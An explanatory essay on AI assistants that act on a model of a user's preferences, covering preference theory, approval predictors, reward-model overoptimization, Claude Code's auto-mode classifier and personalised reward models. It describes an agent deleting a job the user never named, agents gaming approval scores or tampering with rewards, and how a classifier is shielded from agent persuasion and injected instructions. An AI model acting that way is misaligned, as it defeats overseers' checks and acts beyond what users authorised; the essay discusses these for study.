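# AI systems that act on a learned model of what a person wants

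## What does it mean to direct a machine through a model of your preferences?

Most software acts on a user's commands, but some AI systems also act on a prediction of what the user wants. A video site queues the next clip, a chat assistant remembers that its user is vegetarian and leaves the meat out of a recipe, and a personal agent (a program built on a language model that can send messages, buy things and change files) sorts client email while its owner sleeps. The prediction may rest on past choices, ratings, conversations, or notes written by the user or the program. Hobbyists who run personal agents often keep such notes in a plain text file. Mithun MK reports in *Your AI agent will run your errands* (2026) that this file sets out what the agent values and what it will not do without asking.

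When a person gives a machine commands, the person chooses the goals and the machine works out how to achieve them. When the machine also predicts the goals, it is less clear whose goals they are. The machine may still be serving someone else's goals with less prompting, or it may in effect have acquired goals of its own.

### Ana's assistant at four levels

Ana is an invented consultant in Madrid, and an AI assistant books her work travel. It can read her calendar and email, it has a record of her past trips, and it can pay with a company card. It can act for her in four ways:

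1. It carries out a command. Ana types "Book the 6.30 train to Barcelona on Tuesday and the 18.00 back", and the assistant buys those two tickets.
2. It follows a standing rule. In January Ana told the assistant never to book a hotel above €160 a night. It has applied the limit to every trip since, without a reminder.
3. It fills in what a request left unsaid. Ana types "Get me to the Barcelona meeting on Tuesday". She mentions no train or plane, no departure time, no seat and no hotel, so the assistant settles all of these from what it has learned about her.
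4. It acts with no request. A client puts a Barcelona meeting in Ana's calendar. Ana types nothing, and the assistant buys a ticket.

Even a specific instruction requires some inference about what the person wants. "Book the 6.30 train" doesn't settle whether the user still wants the ticket at three times the usual price. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes every file on it. An assistant can also read too much into a request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for Claude, gives the examples of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and may want several, and a user who asks for better flow in an essay and probably doesn't want new content.

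When an assistant fills in details that a person left out, how much it has to infer depends on the person's record. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a test in which requests omit one or more details and the agent has to supply them from earlier sessions. If Ana has taken an aisle seat on nearly every trip, the assistant can reuse that choice (the test's term is recall). If she bought a refundable fare once, in March, that may have been a lasting preference or a one-off, and the assistant needs other evidence before relying on it (induction). If she has never hired a car, it has to infer what she would want from other preferences, perhaps her taste for small, cheap hotels (transfer). Ana sees only the finished booking, so she can't tell which of these the assistant did.

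Assistants that act without a request also differ in whether they ask for approval first. The assistant in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) watches the user's activity with read-only tools, proposes a task, and starts work only if the user accepts. Ana's "yes" to such a proposal is hardly different from a command. *The New Social Image* (2026) reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that act without prior confirmation, as Ana's assistant does when it buys the ticket.

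The command and the unprompted purchase differ in who starts the action and who supplied the preference behind it. One can change without the other. Suppose Ana had written, "Whenever a Barcelona meeting appears in my calendar, book the 6.30 train." The assistant would then act without a request on the day, but it would be following a preference she had stated. *The New Social Image* notes that people are more likely to understand the reasons for an unprompted action when it rests on something they told the system. The case is harder when Ana neither started the action nor stated the preference.

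Ana is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the system acts. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for everyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including Anthropic itself and the businesses that build products on Claude. Ana's employer and the assistant's vendor also have some say over her assistant, but she is the principal here because the trips are hers. *Explicit direction* is an instruction she gives, for one task or as a standing rule. A *preference model* is any learned or stored representation from which a system predicts what its principal wants, such as a trained neural network or a page of notes.

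A *reward model* is a preference model that gives a numerical score to a candidate output or action. If Ana's assistant used one, it might score three itineraries at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and book the highest-scoring one. *Assistant memory* is information about a user that an assistant keeps between conversations and feeds into later ones, such as the fact "Ana's knee surgery was in March" or the preference "Ana likes aisle seats". In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) treat a stored fact as evidence the agent reasons over and a stored preference as "a standing instruction the agent applies".

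That definition doesn't separate the instructions Ana gave from the preferences the assistant inferred, a distinction that matters for her. She gave the €160 limit as an order, while the assistant may have written the note about aisle seats after watching her make bookings. Both may be stored in the same memory as lines of text. Ding and colleagues themselves point out that entries of different kinds in an agent's memory often differ only by a tag.

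### Four things Ana might want from one booking

"What Ana wants" is ambiguous even for a single trip. For a 9.30 meeting in Barcelona on Tuesday, the assistant would book differently depending on whether it went by her choices (what she has done), her stated preferences (what she says she likes), her considered wishes (what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them), or her interests (what is good for her, whether or not she wants it).

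| Guide | What it shows about Ana | What the assistant would book |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | She took the 7.00 flight on eleven of her last twelve trips to Barcelona | The 7.00 flight on Tuesday |
| Stated preferences | She told the assistant in spring that she would rather take the train | The 6.30 train on Tuesday |
| Considered wishes | The 6.30 train arrives twenty minutes before the meeting, and had she known she would have wanted more slack | The Monday evening train and a hotel |
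| Interests | It is her fourth trip in two weeks and she is getting over pneumonia | Nothing, and a video link for the meeting |

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) gives a longer list of things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, choices ("revealed preferences"), considered wishes ("informed preferences"), and moral values. He finds problems with nearly every one on its own.

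A machine can observe a person's choices, but many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell named "degeneracy" in 2000. Ana would book the same eleven dawn flights if she liked flying, if she hated spending the night away from home, or if she always booked too late to get a seat on the train. Gabriel adds that choices are a poor guide to situations that rarely arise, such as emergencies, and that people adapt to what they can get. If Ana's firm used to pay only for flights, her bookings reflect what she learned to put up with. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists similar defects in preferences inferred from behaviour, which may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

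Asking Ana removes some of the guesswork, but her answer will not show how much the preference matters to her. "I'd rather take the train" might express a taste for legroom or a moral objection to flying. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes this complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chat models on people's judgements of their outputs. The method treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a superficial liking or a deep commitment. A reward model trained that way could let a more comfortable seat outweigh a moral objection to flying.

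Ana's considered wishes, meaning what she would want if she were well informed, are closer to what she would stand by, but the assistant can't observe them directly. Somebody has to decide which facts would have changed what she wanted. Gabriel also takes from Hume the point that a perfectly informed and consistent person can still pursue ends that harm her. Ana might know all about pneumonia and still want to go on the trip.

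At that point Ana's interests and her wishes differ. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of well-being (health, security, relationships), which makes interests less arbitrary than they sound. But an assistant that cancels the trip for Ana's own good has overruled her on something that is hers to decide. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing and to respect their right to make decisions within their own life, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In Ana's case that probably means booking the trip and mentioning the video link.

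One response is to stop treating any of the four as the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about those things and can stand in for them, but are not themselves the target. This seems right for Ana, whose flights and remarks are both clues to something she has never spelled out. It leaves open which clue an engineer should trust, and in practice the answer tends to depend on the learning method. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that a technique that infers a reward from observed behaviour captures revealed preferences, while one that tries to strip out cognitive biases is closer to an attempt to capture informed ones. Ana's assistant may therefore follow her choices over her considered wishes because of a training decision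 she never heard about.

### Why anyone wants a substitute for instructions

Ana could reduce this uncertainty by saying what she wants, but she can't say all of it. Gabriel uses the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also cites an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. In a footnote, he borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are parts of larger plans, which are usually partial, and that people fill in the details later. When Ana decides to go to Barcelona on Tuesday, she has not decided on a fare class, so she can't tell the assistant which one she wants.

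Writing a complete request would also take up the time Ana hoped to save. For one trip, it would have to cover times, seats, luggage, refund terms, hotel location and a fallback in case of a strike, and by the time she had typed all that she could have booked the trip herself. Approving the fare, the seat and the hotel one at a time has the same problem, because she would still do the part that needs judgement and leave the assistant only to fill in forms.

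Companies already use defaults to shorten the list of instructions a person has to write. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, meant to let people anticipate its behaviour without writing custom instructions every time. A default is the same for everybody until something overrides it, and under the 2025 *Model Spec* a user's history can override some defaults without an explicit instruction. A preference model instead predicts what Ana in particular wants.

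Gabriel gives a further reason, which concerns more powerful future systems. If they work much faster than people do, people may not be able to direct them immediately and continuously, and the systems will have to make sound decisions by default in situations no one foresaw. Travel booking is slow enough that this isn't a problem yet, and Ana's attention runs out long before the assistant's speed becomes the obstacle.

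*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes the usual design as "act-ahead" assistance, in which a system infers a coming need from context and acts before the person asks. Such a system can anticipate only the kinds of need it can already represent. A record of Ana's bookings has fields for seats and fares but none for whether she should go to Barcelona at all, so the assistant would never suggest the video link in the table above, however well it learned her habits.

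### A fuller instruction, or a goal?

Suppose the assistant has bought Tuesday's ticket unprompted, and bought it on the strength of a preference that Ana never stated.

On one view, directing a machine through a preference model is ordinary instruction, because every instruction needs some interpretation. A human assistant who hears "the usual hotel" and books the place where Ana always stays has obeyed her, and nobody supposes that he has become attached to the hotel. The preference model does the same job with more information. It describes Ana, she can overrule it with a sentence, and any authority it has comes from her decision to hand over her travel. Even the unprompted purchase falls under a broad instruction that she gave early on. An error in the model is like an error in a map, which can send a driver down the wrong road without changing his destination. OpenAI's position fits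 this view. The company expects its models to fill in details autonomously in agentic work while controlling side effects, but it also says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants the models to pursue autonomously. It evidently sees no conflict between asking models to infer a great deal and withholding goals from them.

The opposing view judges the preference model by what it does and gives little weight to where it came from. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and Gabriel, following Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes the reward signal as defining the agent's goal. If a reward model trained on Ana's trips supplies that signal, her predicted preferences are the goal in the field's ordinary sense. This point about terminology does not apply directly to an assistant that only reads notes about her, but the broader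 argument does. Ana's preference model lasts from one conversation to the next, selects among possible actions, and sets off new ones while she is asleep, much as people expect a goal to do. Its origin in Ana proves little, since people take many of their goals from parents and employers and still count as having them.

The argument is strongest when the model is wrong. Suppose Ana stopped preferring trains in June, but in September the assistant is still buying her train tickets when flights would suit her better. She never told it to prefer trains. It buys the tickets because of a record stored inside it. On Ding and colleagues' account, an agent in this position relies on an old entry and seldom checks where it came from, what it covers, whether it still holds or how much weight it deserves.

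Defenders of the fuller instruction can answer that a forgotten standing rule has the same effect. A mail filter goes on sorting newsletters that its owner no longer reads, and no one says it has a goal. But the filter only applies the rule its owner wrote. Ana's assistant can look for another route when the line is closed, split a journey across two tickets, or write to the client and ask for a later start, all to satisfy a preference she never expressed. How much more than this a goal requires is disputed. One proposed requirement is resistance to correction, and by that test the assistant looks harmless, because it stops booking trains if Ana tells it to. But she has to notice the trains first, and she got the assistant so that she would not have to keep track of such things.

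## Can a model that predicts approval stay a limited part of a service?

Ana's assistant comes closest to having a goal when a single preference model lasts from month to month and both chooses and starts the assistant's actions. An engineer could instead limit the model to checking actions that another component proposes. Ana would still get her train ticket, but the model of her tastes would not have started the purchase.

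### General ability without a general agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued for dividing up AI on a much larger scale. Drexler pointed out that AI in use mostly took the form of services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. A *service* performs a bounded task on request and then stops. People who worried about advanced AI usually pictured instead one agent that pursues its own aims and rewrites itself to pursue them better. In Drexler's model, called comprehensive AI services, a large enough collection of services has general intelligence as a whole because it can develop a new service whenever a client needs something that no existing one does. Developers may offer agents too, but progress doesn't depend on them.

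Drexler's main example is translation. A good translation system draws on history, chemistry, idiom and some understanding of human motives, and it improves as it learns more about them, but it only turns one text into another. Drexler argues that training it harder for quality and efficiency would keep its computation on that task, since any other computation is waste. If he is right, a system could also have a detailed model of what people want and use it only to answer questions.

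### Checking one action at a time

An *approval predictor* is a model that estimates whether a person would approve of a particular proposed action. Drexler introduces the idea in a few paragraphs near the start of his report and gives it a chapter later on, with further pieces elsewhere. Put together and applied to Ana, the mechanism works like this:

1. Developers train a model on records of people doing things and other people reacting to them, such as news, novels, advice columns and court records. They also invite the public to invent cases that fool the model, and train it on those.
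2. Another component proposes one action, say a non-refundable €310 ticket to Barcelona. The predictor receives a description of the action and its expected results.
3. The predictor returns a score, perhaps a 0.4 chance that Ana would approve.
4. The surrounding software lets the purchase through, blocks it, or refers it to Ana. Drexler thinks that a model which is unsure whether people would approve may still predict reliably that they would care, and that this combination is a good reason to ask.
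5. The predictor's work ends there. It carries no plan into the next query, and developers retrain it separately, which Drexler thinks protects it from feedback loops in which a system modifies itself.

Drexler's predictor predicts whether people would approve of an action if it had the results described. It doesn't forecast the results, so it could flag a plan whose intended outcome is bad but would miss a rail strike that nobody had predicted.

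The predictor also starts as a model of people in general. Drexler notes that such models would have to handle the variety of human preferences and people's disapproval of each other's preferences. For example, many people would disapprove of a €310 ticket that Ana's firm is happy to pay for. Drexler offers the general model only as a starting point, and fitting a predictor to one person is a separate problem.

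### Taking the action with the highest predicted approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a bolder use of predicted approval in 2014. He imagined a machine called Arthur that estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this an approval-directed agent, in contrast to a goal-directed one, which takes whatever action best brings about some outcome. In chess, Arthur would play the move it predicts Hugh would rate highest, even if another move were more likely to win.

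Christiano expected errors to do less damage in this design. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and Hugh can notice, whereas a machine with a wrongly specified goal has a reason to hide the mistake from anyone who might correct it. Nobody has to decide in advance what Arthur should do in an unforeseen situation, because Hugh's judgement of that situation will decide it.

Drexler thought his predictors could help such an agent interpret a person's ratings in unfamiliar territory. But Christiano's design gives the predictor more power. Drexler's can pass, stop or refer the train ticket, while Christiano's scores the train, the dawn flight, the Monday hotel and the video link, and the highest-scoring option becomes Ana's trip. Christiano warned that Hugh may rate some actions highly only because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises his rating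 may find exactly those actions. He suggested making Arthur's internal steps follow Hugh's approval too, so that Arthur would not look for errors in the ratings, but this was an intuition and he had no working method for it.

The ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse and believes that Hugh knows whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. A yes-or-no approval predictor has the same problem, because a 0.99 chance of Ana's approval is enough for choosing a seat but too low for cancelling a client's contract.

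A newer training method called MONA also trains an agent one step at a time on human approval. In an episode of the podcast AXRP (2025), the host Daniel Filan explains why this might discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. Tampering requires preparatory steps that only bring a benefit later, and those steps earn little reward if training scores each step only on how good it looks to a person at that point.

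### Memory and the power to start work

Whether a predictor stays a limited part of a service depends largely on the software around it. Drexler argues for leaving out memory in a chapter on preventing AI systems from colluding, where he recommends applying fixed copies to many separate problems, so that each decision is a single move with no history. A predictor built this way can't work towards anything over several trips, because it remembers nothing from one check to the next. It can't notice patterns across checks either. Five hotel nights at €155 each are all under Ana's €160 limit, but she might object to the total. The software could supply a log of past bookings with every query without giving the predictor its own memory, but the predictor's answers would then depend on whoever, or whatever, wrote the log.

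Whether the service can start work without being asked also depends on the surrounding software. Suppose a program generates possible purchases all night, uses the predictor to score each one, and buys anything that scores above 0.9. The predictor has the same weights and handles the same kind of query as before, so inspecting it would not reveal that the service now spends Ana's money when she has asked for nothing.

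That program also optimizes against the predictor, since it tries many actions and keeps the ones that score well. Researchers have measured how this affects reward models, which are closely related to approval predictors.

### How a search spoils the prediction

A reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers then train a language model to give answers that score well. Measuring the effect on real quality would take an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then searched for answers that a proxy scored highly and checked them against the gold model. The gold score rose at first but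 later fell while the proxy's score kept rising, which the paper calls overoptimization.

One of their search methods was best-of-*n*, in which the system writes *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the system would have produced without selection. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Real quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-*n*, KL equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is zero for one answer, about 6 for a thousand and about 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to a thousand answers, and it also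 predicted the results up to 60,000.

Random error in the proxy explains part of the loss. If a proxy's score is true quality plus noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does, then on average half of any apparent advantage is noise. Under the simplest assumptions about noise, though, the true score would keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy's. The true score fell instead, so Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise didn't fit those assumptions or something else was also going wrong.

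More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the real gain over the original system:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, *K* is the amount of optimization measured as KL, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given request. The second term arises because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, and the data give no way to tell the others apart. The best one can do is pick the best answer from a limited pool, and its expected quality grows very slowly with the size of the pool. The safe amount of optimization therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With *p* set to 1, going from 3,000 comparisons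 to 300,000 raises the ceiling on expected quality by about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted formula, the square root of a logarithm, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Neither study used human judges, and the theory assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve.

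Checking a single proposed action is the case *n* = 1, where KL is zero. The predictor will still make its ordinary mistakes, but the system isn't searching for them. This is a good argument for using the predictor to veto actions, as Drexler proposes, rather than to choose the highest-scoring one, as Christiano does. The argument is stronger for a predictor fitted to one person, which would have little data to learn from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and Ana will not rate that many itineraries.

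### What language models changed

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* before large language models were in wide use. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a critique posted more than four years later, Drexler's report gives the impression that developers will train a new model from scratch for each task. The report left out foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses.

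Drexler conceded much of this in 2023, when he revisited the report after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems, but a single general technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He thought the services model still held, because developers narrow a general model to a role through further training and prompts. He also thought that general agents had become easier to build than he expected and that somebody would probably build them, although he still saw little extra value in them. He considered the problem of predicting approval solved, because language models already contain models of what people accept, and a system could use one to work out that people don't want to be made happy by forced brain surgery. But he was concerned that a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent.

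The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised doubts in a summary of the report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019). Shah suggested that the report didn't engage with systems that learn or plan while they are running. Even after training ends, a system might plan if it had access to external memory. Shah also expected that a single system trained end to end would outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone could build it, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to abandon separate services.

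In the discussion below the summary, the researcher Wei Dai asked why a bounded planning service, asked for a plan to cure cancer, couldn't return one that causes human extinction. The service would have finished on time and within budget, but its plan would be dangerous. Shah replied that a problem should be easier to find and fix in a written plan than inside the service, though he admitted he couldn't fully explain why. His summary suggests running an approval predictor over every plan as a sanity check. This works only if the predictor judges well on plans unlike anything in its training data, and a service that searched for plans the predictor would approve would run into overoptimization.

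### Auto mode: a predictor that approves in the user's place

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default it used to ask permission for each change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes an alternative called auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

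Routine steps such as reading files or editing inside the project go ahead without review. Before any other action runs, the classifier, a general language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) following fixed written instructions, decides whether to allow it. This is the kind of role that Drexler had in mind in 2023, in which a prompt limits a general model to a narrow job. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier. It also removes the results that the agent's tools return, because they can contain hidden hostile instructions. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse. When it removed the user's messages as well, the classifier blocked things that users had plainly requested.

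The instructions set a stricter standard than predicted approval. Anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user might well have approved, but the classifier is meant to block the deletion because the user had not named that job. By the same standard, Ana would have to approve an aisle seat, however many she had taken before. Anthropic wrote the rule chiefly for what it calls overeager behaviour, where an agent understands the user's aim but goes further than the user would allow.

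The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons at length about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real actions) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
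| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions, but it also lets dangerous actions through more often. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. So it was better at judging harm than at judging what the user had agreed to.

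After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, stop the agent and bring in the user. This cap also limits how much the agent can search for an action the classifier will approve. On Gao and colleagues' formula, best-of-three sampling has a KL divergence of only 0.43. The comparison is loose, because the agent knows why its last attempt failed and can use that in the next one. The cap also applies only during use. If a developer trained the agent to win the classifier's approval, it could make millions of attempts.

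People are a weak standard of comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, so differences in the people or the work may explain some of that gap.

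In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside site. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The classifier doesn't start any work or choose what the agent tries next, so it has stayed close to the limited part that Drexler described. The agent it checks has much more freedom, because it no longer has to stop for a person's approval. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours on large tasks, and says business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes.

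## How does a system learn what one particular person wants?

Ana will never rate enough itineraries to train a reward model on her choices alone, so developers train the model mostly on other people's choices and use hers to adjust it.

### Turning choices into scores

To turn people's choices between pairs of answers into scores, developers mostly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

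$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The percentages depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single score instead of a next word. For each recorded comparison, the training software uses the current scores to compute the probability of the person's actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is larger for less likely choices. The software then changes the model's parameters so that the chosen answer scores a little higher and the rejected one a little lower. This adjustment to the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.1 for a choice the model had rated 90% likely and 0.7 for one it had rated 30% likely. After enough comparisons, the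 predicted rates match the rates in the data. Because the model reads the text of each answer, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose three quarters of a chatbot's users prefer short answers 90% of the time, and the other quarter prefer long ones 90% of the time. The developer trains one preference model on everybody's comparisons. Short answers win 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of them, so the model scores short answers higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, a gap that matches no user's actual preference. A chatbot trained to score well on this model writes short answers for everybody, and a quarter of its users get a length they would reject nine times in ten. More comparisons from the same mix of people would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. With a separate model for each group, the gaps are about +2.2 and −2.2, and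 each group gets the length it prefers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on data with hidden context ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average probability of beating the others, which amounts to a majority vote when there are only two options.

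A majority vote ignores how much each person has at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users gain 1 unit of value from the other material and 20% gain 20 units from the grant information, the grant information is worth more on average (4 units against 0.8), but the other material wins 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that people who know their answers will be pooled have a reason to misreport them, as some voters do in elections.

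Their remedy is to have the model estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide spread suggests that people score the answer differently because of something that isn't in the input. It doesn't show which group Ana belongs to, so the system still needs evidence about her.

Even a model trained only on Ana's choices will average over her different situations if its input leaves them out. For example, she may want one kind of hotel when a client pays and another when she pays herself, or two-line answers on a station platform and full ones at her desk.

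### Adjusting a shared model to one person

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put information about Ana in its input, without changing its parameters. The information can be a description of her, her past choices, or a persona that a language model has written from those choices. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found modest gains from such information when OpenAI's o3 model predicted choices from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds talked to several chatbots and rated the replies. With no information about the person, o3 was right 62.4% of the time. Demographic facts such as age and occupation raised that to 63.3%, and the person's own statement of how an AI should behave raised it more, to 64.2%. Combining that statement with a persona and the person's ratings of which qualities matter raised it to 66.2%.

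Another method describes each user with a short list of numbers, called a user embedding, which stands in for the hidden context. In variational preference learning, one network estimates the list from a few of the user's comparisons, and a shared reward model takes it as an extra input. The estimate is a probability distribution, so it can stay broad when there is little evidence. In the example of short and long answers, a new user has a 25% chance of belonging to the group that likes long ones. If she picks a long answer once, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 75%, and a second such pick raises it to 96%. A system that already knows what kinds of people there are can learn one person's taste from very little data, though the example makes this easy by having only two kinds.

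Mixture methods build each person's reward model from parts that everybody shares:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is an answer, each φ is a base reward function learned from all users, and *w* holds the weights for user *i*. Suppose one base function scores short answers 2.2 higher and another scores long answers 2.2 higher. Weights of (1, 0) describe the group that prefers short answers, (0, 1) describes the group that prefers long ones, and (0.69, 0.31) roughly reproduces the pooled gap of 0.85. Real base functions don't come with labels like "short", and a developer may not be able to tell what a given weight means. Two published methods of this general kind are PAL, which places each person among a set of typical users, and LoRe.

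Fitting a new user's weights from scratch on a handful of choices tends to overfit. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, address this with a method they call Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a good starting point for the weights. Training runs in two nested loops:

1. For each user, the inner loop starts from the shared weights and takes one small training step on a tenth of that user's comparisons.
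2. The outer loop checks how well the adjusted weights predict the user's other comparisons. It then changes the shared weights and the base functions so that the same small step would have worked better.
3. Users whom the adjusted model still predicts badly count for more in the outer loop, so that the model doesn't neglect people with unusual tastes.

A new user goes through only the first step. In the example above, the weights start at (0.69, 0.31) and the step size is 0.1. After the user picks the long answer twice, a lead of 0.85 for short answers becomes a lead of about 0.5 for long ones. Cai and colleagues use two base functions, so the system stores two numbers per person. Using more brought no noticeable gain. Perhaps people differ in few ways that matter here, or perhaps half a dozen conversations are too few to reveal other differences.

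The model in *P-GenRM* writes out its reasoning. It reads three of the user's past choices and the new request, describes the user, and lists criteria with weights. Then it scores each candidate answer against the list. In one example, a person asked for music recommendations, and the model gave helpfulness a weight of 30 and factual accuracy a weight of 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, the model added a criterion for philosophical openness, with a weight of 15. The system stores only the past choices and writes new criteria for each request, so a preference can vary with the situation.

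Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained this model first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the model scored the person's chosen answer higher and whether its written criteria covered preferences that the person had stated or another model had inferred. Accuracy on their main test was 59.8% with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. A fourth choice surely contains something new about a person, so the plateau probably reflects a limit of the model.

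| Method | What the system keeps about Ana | What it needs from her |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the prompt | Text: a description, a persona or past choices | A sentence or a few choices |
| User embedding | A list of numbers, or the choices that produce it | A few comparisons |
| Mixture fitted from scratch | One weight for each base function or typical user | Dozens of comparisons, to judge by LoRe |
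| Meta Reward Modeling | Two weights | Comparisons from about three conversations |
| Written criteria (P-GenRM) | Past choices | Three choices |

Ana could read and correct a persona but could do nothing useful with two weights, although the weights take less storage and would reveal less about her if stolen. In every row of the table, most of the system's information comes from other people, whose choices trained the shared model.

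### How much better than the average?

A personalised model often predicts a person's choices only slightly better than a single model pooled across everyone. Cai and colleagues tested their method, Meta Reward Modeling, on 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each, half of which they kept for testing. It predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a pooled Bradley-Terry model. None of the other personalised methods they tried on that data beat the pooled model. The gap was slightly wider, 69.6% against 67.8%, where each person had supplied 50 to 100 comparisons of text summaries. These margins held up over 20 random splits of the users, but they are so small that a user would hardly notice them.

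Accuracy also varies widely around the average. Meta Reward Modeling was only about 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of that is selection, because when each person is tested on only a few choices, some will get terrible scores by bad luck. Still, a user can't tell from the average whether the system does worse than chance for her.

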